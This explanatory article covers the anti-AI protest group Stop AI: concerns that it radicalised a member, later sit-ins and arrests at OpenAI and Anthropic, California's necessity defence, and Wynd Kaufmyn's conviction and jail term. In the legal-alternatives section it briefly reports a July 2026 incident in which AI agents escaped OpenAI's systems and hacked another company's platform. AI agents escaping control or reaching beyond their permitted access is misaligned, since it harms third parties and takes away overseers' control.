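Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks the warning signs were obvious. In December 2024, almost a year before Kirchner disappeared, she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", the American who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology. In Techdirt she argues that talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people. Her strongest example is a post Reichstadter wrote in September 2024, the month of the first blockades. It said that if people treated AGI developers with precautions that matched the danger,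 many "would have a bullet put through their head". Kirchner compared letting OpenAI build superintelligence to allowing the murder of everyone on Earth.

City Journal similarly argues that Stop AI gave a troubled young man a moral reason for violence, but it also credits the group with alerting the police.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in Goldman's article against conflating groups that want to regulate or pause AI with groups that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment and, at the margins, violence. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame violent acts on the mere existence of protest groups.

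An attack in April 2026 showed how easily people can confuse these groups. After someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said that the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after someone answered with a firm yes.

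Neither side can show what caused Kirchner's alleged behaviour. The other members of Stop AI had heard the same warnings, and they expelled him and called the police. But someone who believes a company is about to murder everyone may find it hard to see why non-violence should be an absolute rule. Hall seems to have recognised part of the problem, since he wanted a more hopeful message and thought disagreement over this had contributed to the falling-out. Valerie Sizemore, one of five co-leaders by April 2026, argued that non-violent organising was all the more important because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

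### Arrests at later protests

Other activists used sit-ins against AI companies in 2026. On 10 August, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, D.C. They had been trained by the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, along with QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. Sunrise said police arrested 13 of the students after two hours, and *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the same number of arrests. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the students talked about jobs, drinking water and the industry's political spending, and that some carried signs reading "OpenAI Bought My Senator".

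None of these reports links the sit-in to Stop AI. Sunrise already knew the tactic, as its members had occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in Congress in 2018 to demand action on climate change.

Stop AI's members took part in a protest on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 100 people gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested at least four, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). A police lieutenant said officers would give the four a ticket and a court date and release them.

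Many in the crowd wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) lists Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, among the protesters. The crowd was much larger than those Stop AI had drawn in 2025, but most people had left before the arrests, so the blockade itself probably did not draw them.

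### From company doors to City Hall

After her sentencing, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was shifting its focus from AI executives to City Hall politicians, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She said the shift had begun before a judge ordered her to keep away from OpenAI. The group had already demonstrated outside City Hall and now planned to lobby the city's supervisors.

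Kaufmyn had particular hopes for Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors. She knew him from City College, where she had been a labour organiser while he sat on the college's board, and he had once come to her divorce party.

Lobbying politicians is a more direct route to a ban than blocking a company's doors, but San Francisco's supervisors cannot ban AGI across the United States or the world. At most they could pass local rules or put pressure on politicians with more power. The group also kept protesting at the companies. Sizemore said in April 2026 that protests at their headquarters were still its focus, and in November its members were back outside Anthropic.

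## What the courts did with the arrests

There are no reports of a trial over the October 2024 blockade or any of Stop AI's other 2024 protests. In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours for helping Stop AI blockade OpenAI's Third Street headquarters on 22 February 2025.

### The necessity defence in California

California judges explain the necessity defence to juries with a standard text, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The defendant has to prove six things:

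1. There was an emergency, and the defendant acted to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
2. The defendant had no adequate legal alternative.
3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed this too.
6. The defendant had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

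Prosecutors normally have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant who argues necessity has to prove that defense, but to a lower standard. According to the law firm Shouse Law, the defendant must show that each of the six points is more likely true than not.

The jury may not get to consider the defence, because a judge can refuse to instruct jurors on it if there is too little evidence. LexPlug's *People v. Miceli* summarises the case of a man who suspected a neighbour of supplying his partner with drugs. The appeal court held that defendants like him need substantial evidence that they had no legal alternative, such as calling the police.

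### How the test applies to the October blockade

Kirchner and Reichstadter would have easily met some parts of the test. They had not contributed to the emergency, because they were not building AI. A peaceful sit-in at a gate is also far less dangerous than human extinction, although a prosecutor could have asked what would happen if the building's other tenants needed to get out quickly.

The defendants' fear seems to have been sincere, but they also had to believe that the blockade was necessary to prevent the harm. Stop AI's claim that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI would have helped show that they believed this, but it would have hurt them when the jury considered what a reasonable person would believe.

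**Was the harm imminent?** The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3402. Duress or Threats* describe the harm in necessity cases as one "in the immediate future". The defendants' best answer is that nobody knows when the last chance to stop AGI will pass, so waiting for an obvious emergency could mean acting too late. In 2025 Reichstadter compared the situation to being pushed towards a cliff without knowing how close the edge was. The instruction also sets no minimum probability. If a building had a 5% chance of collapsing on a crowd this afternoon, most people would call that an emergency, and 5% was the median estimate of the risk from AI in the main survey of AI researchers.

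A prosecutor would reply that the building might collapse today, while the researchers were asked about the next 100 years or given no date. Even Kaufmyn spoke in late 2025 of a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". Stop AI had also announced the October sit-in a week ahead and had already blocked the same gate once, which makes the sit-in look more like a campaign than a response to an emergency.

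**Was there no adequate legal alternative?** In the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway CA3*, the defendant relied on an earlier ruling that necessity can apply when there is no time to go to the authorities or when doing so would be futile. Kirchner and Reichstadter could have pointed to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the state's main AI safety bill, three weeks before the sit-in. But the legislature had passed the bill, which suggests that ordinary politics was making progress. The two men could also have protested legally on the pavement, as Kirchner had in February 2024.

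A prosecutor today could add that critics of AI companies can sue them. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations ask the San Francisco court for an order against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. However, the complaint begins with an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's systems and hacked another company's platform, so nobody could have brought that case in October 2024.

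**Was the belief reasonable?** The defendants could have called experts who take extinction seriously and quoted Sam Altman, who once described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". This might well have persuaded a jury that the danger was real. But a jury that accepted everything the group said about AI could still have convicted, because it is much harder to argue that a reasonable person would have thought it necessary to sit in front of one office gate. OpenAI's staff could work elsewhere, and Stop AI itself expected blockades to work through publicity and political pressure.

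### Mixed results in other protest cases

Stop AI acknowledged that the necessity defence had brought "mixed results" for climate protesters. In Minnesota in 2018, a judge allowed activists who had tried to shut down oil pipelines to argue necessity, but acquitted them before they could do so because prosecutors had not proved that the activists had damaged the pipelines. In Washington State, an appeal court overturned the burglary conviction of Ken Ward, who had closed a pipeline valve, because the trial judge had kept him from arguing necessity. No jury in either case decided that breaking the law had been necessary.

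When protesters who argue necessity are acquitted, it can be hard to tell how much the defence contributed. Unicorn Riot's *Car Marshals Protecting Pro-Palestine Protest Acquitted in Minnesota Court* describes three defendants who agreed to argue necessity and won, but one of them also noted that none of the officers who ticketed them had seen what they did.

The most relevant California ruling came on 30 April 2026, about six weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction, from the Court of Appeal district that includes San Francisco. The defendant, Wayne Hsiung, had led animal rights activists onto a chicken farm and a duck farm in Sonoma County. According to Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the judges rejected the necessity defense for two reasons. First, the activists had prepared far in advance by taking legal advice, hiring a vet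 and training volunteers, so they were not reacting to an emergency. Second, California law gives people a way to report animal cruelty and get officials to act, and there was no evidence that Hsiung had tried it.

Stop AI prepared less elaborately, but the reasoning could clearly be used against any blockade that protesters announce in advance. The second reason would apply less directly, because California has no equivalent procedure for reporting that a company may cause human extinction.

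The court still overturned two of Hsiung's three convictions, holding that he should have been allowed to tell the jury he had honestly, if wrongly, believed that necessity made his actions legal. Such a mistake can be a defence to crimes that require a specific intent, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Kaufmyn faced that charge too, but it is unclear whether her lawyer tried this argument. She would have needed evidence of good faith, such as the opinions Hsiung had from a law professor and a former prosecutor.

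### The chained doors on Third Street

Kirchner and Reichstadter were due in court on 6 January 2025, but there is no account of what happened that day. Both men were back at OpenAI less than seven weeks later.

Before the protest on 22 February, Stop AI said at least six people would risk arrest. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, then chained the doors shut. KQED reports that the office was closed that day, a Saturday.

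The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) reports, based on evidence at Kaufmyn's trial, that OpenAI called 911. Police told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. KTVU, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests for trespassing.

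The February protest was a worse test of the necessity defence than the October sit-in would have been, because the police had offered the protesters a legal alternative a few feet away and blocking a closed office was unlikely to interrupt any AI research. The October sit-in, by contrast, was on a Monday, at a gate that Remmelt thought opened onto public pavement.

### Altman's subpoena and Reichstadter's arrest

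By late 2025 Kaufmyn had joined Kirchner and Reichstadter as a defendant. The three told KQED that they were going to trial to raise awareness, not to prove their innocence. Stop AI said it would be the first time in history that a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction.

In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena, an order to testify, on stage at a San Francisco theatre where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Altman's lawyers asked the court to cancel it. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. She also issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had disappeared and missed the hearing.

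According to Gazetteer SF, the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it and thought Altman's testimony would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the necessity defence. But no report of the trial mentions Altman testifying.

The trial date moved from 21 November to 5 December, then to 29 January 2026. On 4 December, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI's headquarters. A judge had ordered him to stay away from the premises after an earlier arrest, but on 3 December he had announced on X that he would keep protesting there. He was still in the county jail without bond on 5 December. This was close to Stop AI's original plan to have members jailed while awaiting trial. However, Reichstadter was out by the time Kaufmyn's trial began, and she was the one who went before a jury.

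### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail but guessed that she would get about 30 days. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to ask the judge to allow the necessity defence. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days with that defence and less without it.

On 9 June 2026 District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours:

- interfering with a business
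- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

California law also applies the last offence to people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police order them to leave, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end", but she gave no example of anyone the protesters had endangered.

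Later reports differ on how many convictions remain. Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment free speech issues. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists only the other three. But Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, which covered her time in jail, still included interfering with a business. Mishaan was in the best position to know, though the court file would settle it.

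It is also unclear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Stuart Russell, a UC Berkeley AI researcher who has long warned about the technology, testified as an expert witness, and Kaufmyn was surprised that the jury convicted her after hearing him. His evidence would have been most useful for showing that her fear was reasonable. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a Hebrew news report, says that Kaufmyn failed to convince the jury that her fear justified breaking the law. Russell's testimony and the ynet report suggest that the jury weighed necessity, but they don't prove it. A judge can hear such evidence and then decide that it is too weak to put the defence to the jury. The District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity.

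If Begert let the jury consider the defence, the verdict means that ordinary people heard a leading expert and still did not think the blockade was justified. Otherwise, the jurors decided only whether Kaufmyn had done what she admitted doing.

### Fourteen days in jail

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven under California's credit rules. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She went to jail on 14 August 2026.

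From the county jail, Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! that AI systems might eventually take control and kill everyone. She spent more of her short statement on harms she said were already happening, including surveillance, job losses, suicides and the use of AI in Israel's war in Gaza. Remmelt had suggested a similar emphasis in October 2024.

The sentence was light compared with some that climate activists have received in Britain. Index on Censorship (2025) reports that Ella Ward of Just Stop Oil, which Stop AI had taken as a model, got 18 months for planning to disrupt Manchester Airport. Police had arrested Ward before the protest could begin. Disrupting an airport could affect far more people than chaining the doors of a closed office, and English law is different, so the comparison is weak evidence of how California would treat a larger blockade.

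### The unresolved cases

The charges over the 2024 protests were apparently still pending in December 2025, when KQED wrote that the three defendants were awaiting trial over protests that had started the previous year. Kaufmyn's trial did not resolve them, since the District Attorney's account of it covers only the events of 22 February 2025. Gazetteer SF called her the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had heard the case against Kirchner and Reichstadter before hers. No source says whether prosecutors dropped the 2024 charges, settled them or left them open.

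The outcomes of Reichstadter's case over the February blockade and of his December 2025 arrest are also unknown. He was out of custody in November 2026, when he joined a blockade of Anthropic and police arrested him again. Kirchner's case cannot progress far while he is missing.

There is no report of an appeal against Kaufmyn's conviction. After the sentencing, Mishaan said only that she would challenge the stay-away order, and nobody has reported the result.

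### How the forum's legal warnings turned out

Jason, a former appeals court clerk, warned in an October 2024 comment on Remmelt's post that the legal plan might fail even if the protesters won. He had not looked up California law because he wanted to avoid giving legal advice, but most of what he wrote has proved correct.

His prediction that police would release the protesters without a trial was partly right. Prosecutors brought charges, as Remmelt had expected, but the campaign's only known trial came more than a year and a half after the October sit-in and was about a different protest.

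Jason also pointed out that an acquittal would not bind other courts, because binding precedents come from appeal courts and prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. Remmelt replied that he had always doubted that one win would give the group "a free pass every time". An acquittal might still persuade another judge or discourage prosecutors from bringing similar cases, but Stop AI has not won one, so this is untested. Defendants can appeal a conviction, as Hsiung did after losing at trial in 2023, but the ruling in his case did not come until 2026, and it made the necessity defense harder for protesters to use.

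Finally, Jason warned that even a favourable precedent would not stop police from removing protesters or OpenAI from suing them. Remmelt accepted removal as part of protesting. He had not thought about lawsuits, but noted that Kirchner had no money to hand over and that a civil case might be a chance to present evidence against OpenAI. Police did remove protesters in February 2025, but no source reports that OpenAI sued.

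Stay-away orders, which neither man mentioned, have turned out to be a simpler way to discourage repeat blockades because prosecutors do not need to win a trial first. Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly ignoring one. Kaufmyn's order still allows her to protest across the street from OpenAI, but she risks another arrest if she sits in front of its doors again.
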